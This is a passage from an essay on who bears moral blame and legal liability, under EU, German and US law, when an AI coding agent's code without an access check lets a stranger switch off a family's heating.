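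Developers seem to make a similar distinction. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as the AI's share of it grew, but their willingness to accept accountability for it in live systems stayed fairly stable. However, people may be more willing to accept accountability in a study than after the code has caused harm.

### The responsibility gap

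*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines break the usual rule, under which the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual specifies and the manufacturer is responsible for one that doesn't. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings during use. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

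One of his examples, genetic programming, comes close to a coding agent. A process of random variation and selection produces the program, so the programmer creates software whose exact code she does not know and cannot check.

Unlike the lift, which goes on changing after the sale, the heating endpoint is a few fixed lines that anyone at the company could have read before release. Matthias himself accepts that a programmer can rightly be held responsible for an ordinary program whose statements people can inspect and correct. Although the agent may be unpredictable, the code it returns is predictable, and Camargo notes that a probabilistic generator can produce a fully reproducible defect.

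A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that people can read the code in principle but not in practice. Matthias includes machines that people cannot supervise for economic reasons. He also rejects having an expert check every result, because the machine is meant for places where no expert is available. A company that merges 300 changes a month but has enough reviewers for only 100 is in a somewhat similar position.

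But the company put itself in that position by choosing not to check the code. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* makes the general point that if people release agents for which no human can fairly be responsible, they will have decided to do so. Similarly, a landlord who never tests the smoke alarms is to blame when one fails, even if he could not have predicted which one it would be.

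The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that executives can be responsible for a mistake they could not have foreseen exactly, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Missing access checks are among the best-documented mistakes in web software, so they easily meet this condition.

In some cases, Matthias would still be right that nobody deserves blame. A company might have reviewed and tested its code well and limited the damage any one flaw could do, yet still shipped a kind of flaw nobody had seen before. He notes that societies already deal with blameless accidents by spreading the cost, for example through insurance. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability largely together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because someone may still have a duty to repair the harm even when nobody is to blame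 for it.

### Many hands

A more common difficulty is that too many people had some control. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He argued that we should instead ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

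In his 2017 essay he goes through the excuses that people in organisations tend to give, and three of them fit the heating company well:

- **"Somebody else would have approved it."** If this excuses the reviewer, it equally excuses each colleague who might have taken the reviewer's place. Nobody would then be responsible for an approval that somebody gave.
- **"I didn't know."** Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent.
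- **"I had no choice."** This usually means that the choices were unpleasant, like those of Aristotle's sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The person is still responsible for choosing among the options that were realistically available.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning its software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four.

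Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as an inevitable bug changes with the tools available, so a kind of error that nobody can reasonably prevent now may later count as sloppy work. A missing ownership check already counts as sloppy work, since a test with a second user would have exposed it.

Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A coding agent does far more than a bullet, and Cooper and colleagues allow that such a system may be said to make a choice, but they say it lacks the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. Some philosophers might dispute this. But finding the model at fault would do little for the family, because the model cannot pay for new pipes, and the people who chose to use it would still have to explain why they did.

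In 2010, a group of computing professionals and academics tried to put such ideas into five short rules. By 2012, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed them (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012, *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*). Under the first rule, the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects, and they share that responsibility with anyone who knowingly uses it. Under the second, responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", so one person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people are involved.

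Compensation has to add up to the cost of the damage, but blame has no fixed total to divide. If two caretakers each promise to check that a door is locked, and each skips it expecting the other to do it, each is as much at fault as if they had been alone. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, similarly holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation.

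The rules do not settle how much blame each person deserves, and when everybody shares a responsibility, it can easily happen that nobody acts on it. Thompson therefore recommends naming, in advance, people who must look for weaknesses in how the organisation works and get them fixed. These people need to know the organisation well and also be independent of those whose work they oversee, two requirements that tend to conflict. A small company could at least name one person, other than whoever sets the release dates, to manage the rules on who may access what.

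### Blame on the nearest human

When an automated system fails, the public often blames whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, though, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the filters. In her second case, an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots reacted wrongly. News coverage focused on the pilots,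 though Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

The reviewer at the heating company is in a similar position. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, a blog post from March 2026, predicts that individual developers will be blamed for serious failures, with model companies saying they never intended unsupervised use and managers saying they relied on their technical staff. The post's example is James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. His case shows that an engineer can be punished for what an organisation did, but he took part in a deliberate deception, so it tells us little about someone who missed a flaw while rushing.

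Better evidence comes from *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), which compares the terms of four coding agents with their product documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and records an approval if the risk is below a threshold someone set earlier. The user can therefore be responsible for a judgement that no person made at the time.

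Some proposals for better accountability could place more blame on people who have little control over the code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* would leave the final decision to merge with people and permanently link every judgement an AI makes to the person who authorised its use. This would stop people from shifting responsibility to the AI, but a reviewer who has two minutes for each change gains no control from being named in the record. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reports that respondents expected people to stay in charge for the sake of accountability, and warns that authority over the actual evaluation may become less clear as tools take over parts of it.

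The nearest human may be a crumple zone and still share the fault. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, did shut off the pumps. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. Investigators traced overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine to its software, but they had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known. Blame is probably most unfair in the first days after a failure, when the only name anybody can find is the one on the approval.

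### Dividing the blame at the heating company

The developer who requested the code probably deserves more blame than the one who reviewed it. The requester wrote that users should control "their" home, and so knew the rule that the code failed to enforce and could have checked it in a few minutes with a second account. The reviewer may not have known the rule, and saw only a few lines that looked correct. Approving code without understanding it is still a fault, though a small one compared with the harm of a flooded flat.

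Many programmers would be stricter. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines what well-known developers have written about working with agents. Simon Willison considers it a dereliction of duty to hand colleagues untested generated code, and Mitchell Hashimoto urges people never to ship such code without a thorough manual review. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes one workplace's rule that "it is never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI."

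This is a good norm for people who control their own workload, as Willison and Hashimoto largely do. An employee who has to approve forty changes by Friday does not have that control. The norm rightly stops people from blaming the machine, but they should still be able to hold the employee's manager responsible.

The manager tripled the number of changes without adding reviewers. The manager may not have known what an ownership check is, but Thompson's test depends only on whether they should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. Strong pressure to finish quickly is one of his examples of a warning sign. The manager also had the power to slow the work down, which the reviewer lacked, and so probably deserves more blame.

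The company that shipped the code numbered the homes in sequence, used a database account that could change all of them, and had no test for access by strangers. Perhaps no single employee made these choices alone. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson thinks the answer has little practical importance, since people can condemn or fine an organisation either way. The company took the family's money and can still change the product, so it owes them the explanation and the repair.

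The tool vendor contributed through the harness, and could make it block code when the agent has recognised a risk in it, as Deng and colleagues recommend. The model developer was less directly involved and could not have foreseen this app, but it could have foreseen that its model would sometimes leave out access checks. It should measure how often this happens, try to reduce it and publish the results.

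Responsibility at this level may have one practical advantage. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that problems in a large company's software are easier to identify than anonymous people's bad behaviour, and that the company is easier to pressure and its software easier to change. Correcting one model could prevent the same flaw in thousands of products. But Masley's example is ChatGPT, whose maker everybody knows. The family knows only the heating company and may never learn which model wrote the endpoint.

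### How different facts would change the judgement

Suppose the agent had ended its work with a note that it had not checked whether the user owned the home. A developer who read this and merged the code anyway could not claim ignorance, and would be far more to blame than in the original story. But if the note were the ninetieth warning that day and most of the others had been false alarms, the developer's failure to act on it would be easier to understand, and some of the blame would move to whoever left the team with a tool whose warnings people had learned to ignore.

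Now suppose the reviewer had 60 changes to approve in a day and each needed at least 15 minutes, which adds up to at least 15 hours. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the reviewer cannot be at fault for failing to read everything carefully. But colleagues take an approval to mean that somebody has reviewed the code. The reviewer could have refused to approve the unread changes, left them waiting, or told the manager which ones nobody had checked. A reviewer who did that and was overruled has done what could fairly be expected, and the manager takes on most of the blame. A reviewer who approved the changes without saying anything keeps some of the blame, though less if they would have lost their job for speaking up.

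Finally, suppose the tool vendor had advertised that its agent produces secure code. Under the traditional rule that Matthias describes, the manual determines what the operator may rely on, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as specified. A promise matters more the more specific it is. A professional should know better than to rely on an advertising phrase like "secure by design". But if the vendor stated that the agent tests every endpoint for access by other users, the heating company would have a reason to skip its own test, and the vendor would be seriously to blame if the statement was false. The company would still owe the family a repair, because the family relied on the company and had probably never heard of the vendor.

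### What professional codes require

Two codes of ethics are especially relevant to software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted the current version of its code in 2018. The Software Engineering Code, which the ACM shares with the IEEE Computer Society, dates from 1999. Both predate coding agents, but the duties they set out do not depend on who or what wrote the code.

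| Subject | ACM Code | Software Engineering Code |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Judge whether a task is within one's competence, and tell the employer or client if it is not | Work within one's competence, and be honest about gaps in experience and education |
| Avoiding harm | Avoid unjustified harm, including damage to property and loss of information, and undo or reduce unintended harm | Act in the public interest, and report dangers in the software to the right people |
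| Approving work | Evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, and design them to be secure | Approve software only with good grounds to believe that it is safe, meets its specification and has passed appropriate tests |

The Software Engineering Code's rule on approval applies most closely to the heating app. The passing tests were weak evidence that the endpoint kept strangers out, so the approval did not meet the rule. The Code also bars managers from asking engineers for anything that conflicts with it, which would cover a demand to approve changes that nobody has time to assess.

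Neither code requires anyone to read every line. A reviewer could have good grounds for approval without doing so, for instance if someone has tested that row-level security blocks unauthorized users. Developers who want to replace line-by-line reading with better checks could therefore do so, provided that the checks cover the relevant danger.

Competence is harder to judge. An agent lets a developer produce working code in a language or field they barely know, so incompetence no longer shows in the usual way, as a program that doesn't run. The heating developer may be able to build a payment system this way without being able to tell whether it is safe. On a sensible reading of both codes, the relevant competence is the ability to judge the result.

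The codes of ethics have limited force. In most countries people can release software without joining a professional body or holding a licence, and the ACM's most severe penalty for a member is expulsion. The codes' main practical use may be that employees can cite them when refusing to approve unread code.

### Whether customers should be told

The fifth of the 2010 rules forbids deceiving users, even implicitly, about an artifact or its foreseeable effects. Saying nothing about generated code is deceptive only if customers reasonably assume that people wrote it. Most customers would have assumed so in 2015, but by late 2026 that assumption is much less reasonable.

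The better argument for disclosure is that customers bear part of the risk and cannot inspect the code. A family that knew how the app was made might have kept an ordinary thermostat. But customers would learn very little from a label reading "contains AI-generated code". The same label would appear on a product that engineers had tested for months and on one that somebody had built over a weekend, and soon it would be on nearly everything. Companies might also treat it as a disclaimer, as if customers who had seen the label had agreed to the risk.

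Customers have a stronger claim to know what the company did to make the product safe, such as whether anyone checked that strangers cannot reach their data, than to know who wrote the code. A company that advertises human review of all its code must carry out that review. If nobody with any knowledge of security has looked at a product, customers should know that before they hand over personal data, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

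After a failure, the company also owes the people affected an explanation. The family can fairly ask how a stranger got into their account, and an honest answer may include that an agent wrote the endpoint and a colleague approved it without noticing the missing check. The heating company could not give a full answer because nobody had saved the request. The recorded approval would not supply the missing information, and Farrag and Saber found no mention in the tools' documentation of anything that would record whether the user had done the checking that the terms require. A company that expects to answer for its software therefore has a moral reason to keep better records than its tools do.

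### Amateurs and software that would not otherwise exist

There are good reasons to release generated code despite its flaws. There is no good evidence that the best agents write less secure code than professionals do, so using one of these agents is not careless in itself. Delay also harms people, for instance when a company takes months to repair a known flaw that an agent could have fixed in a day. Some useful software exists only because agents made it cheap enough to build.

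Suppose a volunteer at a food bank, who cannot program, uses an agent to build an app for planning deliveries. No company would have built it for so few users. The app saves hours every week, and fewer people miss a delivery. It also holds names, addresses and medical diets. The volunteer could easily release it without the check that the heating app lacked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that people with little programming knowledge may have difficulty finding vulnerabilities in what they build.

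Barring amateurs from releasing software that holds other people's data, as some would, ignores what people would use instead. The food bank's alternative may be a spreadsheet that thirty volunteers can open and copy, which is hardly safer. A ban would be simple to apply, but it would mainly affect small groups that cannot afford a developer and would not stop careless professionals.

Amateurs can still deserve some blame even when they are doing their best. The volunteer does not know what an ownership check is, but knows they can't judge whether the app is safe, which is enough to give them a duty to be careful. The 2010 rules apply to anyone who develops or deploys software, paid or not. The people on the delivery list did not choose this risk, and they can't easily refuse it if they need the food.

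What the volunteer may do should depend on who would be hurt if the app failed. Someone whose app holds only their own recipes needs no permission. The delivery app could store a first name and a collection time and leave the addresses on paper. If it must hold addresses and diets, someone competent should first test whether one person's account can be used to open another person's record, which might take an afternoon. If the volunteer cannot find anyone to do this, the app should not hold that data, even if it would be very useful.

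Companies that sell these tools to non-programmers also carry more responsibility than those that sell to professionals. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analyzes the tools' terms of service and finds that they give users both the rights to the output and the duty to verify it. The paper argues that this arrangement made sense when a person did most of the work and the model was a sophisticated autocomplete. The arrangement makes the least sense for customers who bought the tool because they cannot program. A vendor that advertises to these customers knows that they cannot check the code, so it should either make the safe settings the default or refuse to publish an app that exposes its users' records.

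## Who must compensate people harmed by defective software

The family need new furniture, and the landlord company has lost rent and has a flat to repair. The stranger who switched off the heating owes money to both, but the police may never find him, and he may be unable to pay. The family and the landlord will probably seek compensation from the heating company. Whether they get any depends on which kinds of legal claim they can bring.

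### Contract, negligence and strict liability

A buyer can use a contract claim to enforce what the seller promised. The family bought the app, so they can demand a working app or a refund, and most legal systems also allow some claim for damages. The landlord has no contract with the seller, so he or she cannot bring a contract claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law expects. People outside the contract, including the landlord, can sue for it. Negligence is hard to prove because the claimant generally has to show what a careful company would have done, and the company holds most of the evidence about how the software was made.

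Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof that anyone was careless. The heating company would have to pay even if its reviewer had spent a whole day checking the endpoint. In return, the law limits who can claim and for what.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What the claimant must normally prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer | A broken promise and the resulting loss |
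| Negligence | Anyone the carelessness foreseeably harmed, including companies | Carelessness, damage and the link between them |
| Strict liability (EU) | People, but not companies | A defect, damage and the link between them |

### Software as a product

For four decades, lawyers in Europe disputed whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive (PLD), ends that dispute by listing software as a product in Article 4. The PLD's preamble adds that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or accessed over the internet. The faulty endpoint is therefore covered even though it runs on the company's server and not on the family's phone.

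The PLD applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text put the cutoff at December 9, which would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of progress in the member states, reports that a correction has since fixed the date.

Suppose the heating company first releases its app on December 15, 2026, and the stranger attacks in January. The PLD clearly applies. It would be less clear if the app had been on sale since 2024 and the remote control had arrived as an update. The PLD's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A modification is substantial if it qualifies as such under product-safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change what the product does in a way that the maker did not foresee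 in its first risk assessment, and must also create or increase a danger. An app that used to display the temperature and can now switch off the heating would probably qualify, but a small update to an old app might not.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. If the heating company builds a volunteer's free package into its app, then under the preamble the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the package's defects. The PLD probably doesn't cover the food-bank volunteer either, because it applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. However, a product can still be covered even if it is supplied free of charge.

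Very small businesses have no such exemption. Januschewsky (2026) is an Austrian who builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to release his first app for other people. He argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the PLD matters more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build software. The PLD does not cover the tools that only he uses, because he never places them on the market.

### Which losses count

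Article 6 of the PLD covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The family can claim for all the damage to their furniture, because the PLD drops the old law's €500 deduction for property damage. If they owned the flat, they could also claim for the walls and pipes.

But the flat belongs to a company, and only natural persons can claim under the PLD, so the landlord gets nothing for its pipes, floors or lost rent. A self-employed tenant would also get nothing for equipment used only for work. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin who advised the German parliament on its new law, calls the result absurd. His *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) gives the example of a road accident caused by a defective product, where the owner of a private car can use the strict rule but the owner of a delivery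 van hit in the same accident cannot.

The limit is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop used for both work and private life is covered, but the preamble excludes data used even partly for work. If one of the parents had used the household's heating records to claim a tax deduction for a home office, the company could argue that they are no longer covered.

Even for purely private records, the compensation may be very small. Under the preamble, people whose lost data can be restored for free have not necessarily suffered a material loss, so this part of the claim could fail if the heating company has a backup. Wagner expects claims over private data to be small in general, since German law covers the cost of replacing things but not their sentimental value.

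Whether the company must pay the family's hotel bill may depend on why they moved out. The PLD covers all material losses that result from covered damage, but not purely financial loss. The bill follows from damage to the family's property if they left because their beds were soaked, but the company could argue that it doesn't if they left only because the landlord's walls were wet.

| Loss | Under the PLD | Other possible claims |
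|---|---|---|
| Family's furniture | Covered | Contract, negligence |
| Family's private records | Covered, if replacing them costs money | Data-protection law |
| Family's ordinary distress | Not covered by itself | Data-protection law |
| An app that no longer works | Not covered | Contract |
| Landlord company's pipes and floors | Not covered | Negligence |
| Landlord company's lost rent | Not covered | Negligence, as a result of the damage to the flat |

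### What makes the app defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the standard is what the public at large may expect, so this family's hopes and the developer's good intentions do not matter. A court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the other devices it connects to and the cybersecurity requirements that apply. The preamble explicitly states that a vulnerability can make a product defective.

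A vulnerability is not necessarily a defect. The public may not be entitled to expect software that withstands a foreign intelligence service. But people who buy an app to control their heating can surely expect that another customer cannot control it by changing one number.

A notice that the app "contains AI-generated code" would have done little to help the company in court because, according to the PLD's preamble, a maker cannot make a defective product safe by listing what might go wrong. But under the PLD, a later, better version is not proof that the earlier one was defective, so the company can release the corrected endpoint without conceding the case.

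### Who has to pay

The heating company is the manufacturer under the PLD, whose definition includes anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. The company would therefore have the same status whether an employee, a contractor or an AI agent had written the endpoint.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. They can claim from a distributor only if it fails to name a responsible company within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an app store, but only if it presents the app in a way that would lead an average customer to think the store itself was the supplier.

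When several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can demand the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit a company's liability to the family, so a clause in the app's terms excluding all liability for damage would not block this claim. The companies' contracts with each other largely determine how they divide the cost.

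The stranger's part in the damage does not reduce what the company owes. Article 13 sets this rule for third parties in general, and the preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the sum, for instance if they negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Here the flaw was on the company's server, where the family could not have installed anything.

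### Proving the claim

The family still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and they cannot see the code. Under Article 9, once they have shown the court enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can also require the company to compile scattered material into a form a judge can follow.

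At the heating company, that would mean the session log on the developer's laptop, the pull request and the server's record of who changed home 20417. In its notes on its bill, published by the Bundestag, the German government estimates that such a disclosure would take a company about 40 minutes. That seems optimistic for a software project with records in three places.

Wagner points out that the Article 9 right to obtain evidence applies only once a lawsuit has begun, and only against the defendant. If the tool vendor has kept a copy of the session but is not being sued, the family cannot use Article 9 to get it.

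Article 10 then allows the court to presume certain facts. The company can try to disprove each of them.

| What the court presumes | When | In the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company does not disclose the evidence it must | Applies if the company holds back the session log |
| A defect | The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage | Security duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could count once they apply |
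| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | Doubtful, because the app did exactly what the request told it to do |
| The causal link | The damage is typical of the defect | Likely, since pipes freeze when heating goes off in January |
| A defect, the link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or link is likely | Probably not needed, because anyone with two accounts can demonstrate the flaw |

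Wagner points out that the second presumption, in Article 10, seems to conflict with Article 7. Under Article 7, a product that breaks safety law appears to be defective automatically, while under Article 10 the court only presumes the defect, so the company could still disprove it. He expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict.

The rules on evidence may also favour a company that keeps poor records. Nobody saved the developer's request, so the company has nothing to disclose, and the presumption for withholding evidence would presumably not apply. But missing records are a poor defence to strict liability, where the family do not need to show that anyone was careless. The lack of records might well hurt the company more than the family, for example if the company wants to blame the tool vendor.

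The family have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years where an injury was slow to appear.

### Defences, and what nobody could have known

Article 11 lists the ways a company can escape liability. Several concern distributors, component makers and people who modify products. A manufacturer can also prove that it never put the product on the market, or that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. None of these defences depends on who or what wrote the code. The usual defence that the defect appeared only after the sale does not cover software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls.

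The company's best hope would be the state-of-knowledge defence, also called the development risk defence. It applies if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at release or at any time while the company controlled the product. Under the preamble, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it does not help that the reviewer had never heard of the problem.

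The defence would fail for the missing ownership check, because the weakness is publicly known and easy to test for. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw in the finished code, so it does not matter whether anyone knew the agent would leave out the check that day. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence.

The defence could matter more for obscure flaws, but progress in AI probably weakens it. A memory error that experts had missed for 20 years might once have counted as undiscoverable, but that argument is much weaker if a model available to any paying customer can now find it overnight. Under the PLD, what was knowable at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product also matters, so a company that can still send updates cannot rely only on what was known on release day. The outcome is less clear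 if the only model able to find a flaw was one that its developer had shared with a few selected partners, because a court would have to decide whether such knowledge was "accessible".

Member states may also drop the defence in some circumstances. Finland has never allowed it and plans to keep excluding it. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, nine countries have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular products.

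### Could the tool vendor be liable?

A small company may be unable to pay for one flooded flat, let alone a thousand. The tool vendor is often much richer, so the family's lawyer will want to know whether the family can sue it too. The PLD makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the product's manufacturer. It is unsettled whether code written by an agent is such a component.

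The vendor would begin with the preamble, under which information is not a product, and information includes media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". A coding agent returns source code, which is text. The vendor would argue that it supplied something like an interactive programming manual, and that the heating company turned the text into software by running it. Wagner's view of a related problem supports this argument. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a newspaper's bad health advice was not a defective product, and Wagner concludes that a chatbot's bad medical advice would also fall outside the new law.

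The family's lawyer would start from the articles, which are binding, whereas the preamble only helps to interpret them. The articles define a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. The endpoint is an intangible item, and the company integrated it. The word "mere" in the preamble also suggests code that somebody reads or publishes, rather than code that runs on a server and switches off a family's heating. The German government's notes give this reading some support, since they say that a component's maker can be liable even if the component would not be a product by itself. But their example is a digital service connected to a product, and they repeat elsewhere that pure source code is not software.

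Even if the second reading is right, the vendor has another defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect results from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. The vendor would say that the developer never asked for an ownership check. The family's lawyer would answer that the developer asked for users to be able to change the settings of "their" home, and that any competent programmer would have understood this to require one.

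For an ordinary coding agent, the vendor probably has the better argument, because it did not know what the product was and the customer could have inspected the code before running it. The argument is weaker for a service that writes, hosts and publishes an application for a customer who cannot program, because that vendor also supplies and operates the running software. The heating company remains liable for the finished app in both cases.

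### Adoption across Europe

Member states had to put the PLD into national law by December 9, 2026. Many were late. By August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky.

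If the family live in a country that has missed the deadline, they might have to rely on the older rules, under which software's status was disputed, or claim compensation from the state for its delay. National courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as that law's wording allows, but they generally cannot apply the directive itself against a private company.

The national laws should be nearly identical, because the PLD forbids countries to give more or less protection than it does, except where it says otherwise. But differences are appearing. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The PLD probably doesn't permit this.

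The landlord company will have to use ordinary national law. In Germany that means negligence, under which courts have long compensated businesses for damage to their property. The founding case, from 1968, concerned a farmer's chickens that died after a vaccination, and the court required the manufacturer to show it was not at fault. In June, Faegre Drinker considered it unsettled whether such claims survive alongside the PLD. According to the government's notes, they do, and the PLD preserves claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness.

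The landlord will have a harder time getting evidence, since the new right to disclosure apparently does not extend to negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation in fault-based cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Wagner thinks this was the right decision, but he finds it absurd that a victim's right to see evidence depends on the legal basis of the claim. The proposal might not have helped the landlord anyway, because the heating app is an ordinary program, even though an AI system wrote part of it.

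### Damages under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the family a separate claim. Article 82 entitles anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation to compensation from the organisation that decides how their data is used, which here is the heating company. The company must protect personal data with appropriate security, and the deleted household records were personal data.

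This claim covers harm that the PLD leaves out. If the stranger had only read the records and worked out when the family were away, nothing would have been destroyed, and the PLD's preamble treats such leaks as a separate matter. Under the GDPR, the family could still claim for the leak and for distress. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must still prove some damage.

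A second decision from 2023 is even closer to the heating case. After hackers published data about millions of people stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that fear of misuse can count as damage. The organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. The organisation is not excused merely because someone else carried out the attack.

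Given that burden of proof, records of security tests, an audit and a reviewer who had enough time would help the heating company, but it has very little evidence to put before the court.

The two claims can overlap, but the family cannot collect twice for the same loss. According to the German government's notes, the PLD also protects non-personal data, and a PLD claim is against the product's manufacturer, who may or may not also control the data.

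### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so the outcome can depend on the state where the pipes burst. The family's safest claim would be negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would, and that this caused the damage. The missing check is strong evidence, and the manager's failure to add reviewers would also interest a jury.

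The company would reply that a criminal caused the flood. Under the usual rule, someone else's crime does not excuse carelessness if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Here the crime was a stranger gaining access, which an ownership check exists to prevent. But many US states, unlike the EU, would let a jury assign part of the fault to the criminal, and in some of them the family could then collect only the company's share of the damages.

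Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when a company has been careful. Suppose the heating company had tested every endpoint with a second account, paid for an independent audit and still shipped a subtle flaw. An American jury could decide that the company had not been negligent. Under the PLD, its care would be irrelevant if the app was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

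The economic loss rule is a further obstacle in the United States. In most states, it prevents people from suing in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses, so they must rely on a contract if they have one. The idea is that buyers and sellers can agree in advance how to divide such risks, and that without the rule a single mistake could make a company liable to a very large number of people.

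The rule would not block the family's claim, because their furniture was ruined. It would probably not block the landlord's claim either, because the lost rent resulted from water damage to its building. So an American landlord could be better off than a European one under the PLD. If the pipes had held but the tenants had moved out because the flat was cold and stopped paying rent, the landlord would have lost the same rent without any damage to its property. In most states, it would probably recover nothing.

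Most software failures are more like the second case, since people lose time and money but nothing is broken. The rule therefore protects software companies more than it protects makers of boilers. Courts make exceptions. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of a hospital group sue their employer over stolen personal data, although their losses were financial, because it had a duty to store the data with reasonable care. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim of gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had grounded flights the year before.

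American law also has strict liability for products, but courts disagree about whether software is one. An influential 1998 summary of the law defines products as tangible things, plus other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a guidebook to wild mushrooms was not a product, even though readers who relied on it had fallen seriously ill. The court suggested that software might be different, because people buy it for what it does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, and treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

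That distinction should favour the family. Their complaint is about what the heating app did when it received a request, and nobody was harmed by reading its code. But the Florida ruling came before any trial and does not bind courts in other states.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, AB 316, has been in force since January 1, 2026.

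The heating company could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent left out the check autonomously. The tool vendor could not use this defence either, because the law also names those who develop AI. Both keep their other defences, and can still argue that the AI did not cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people, including each other, were at fault.

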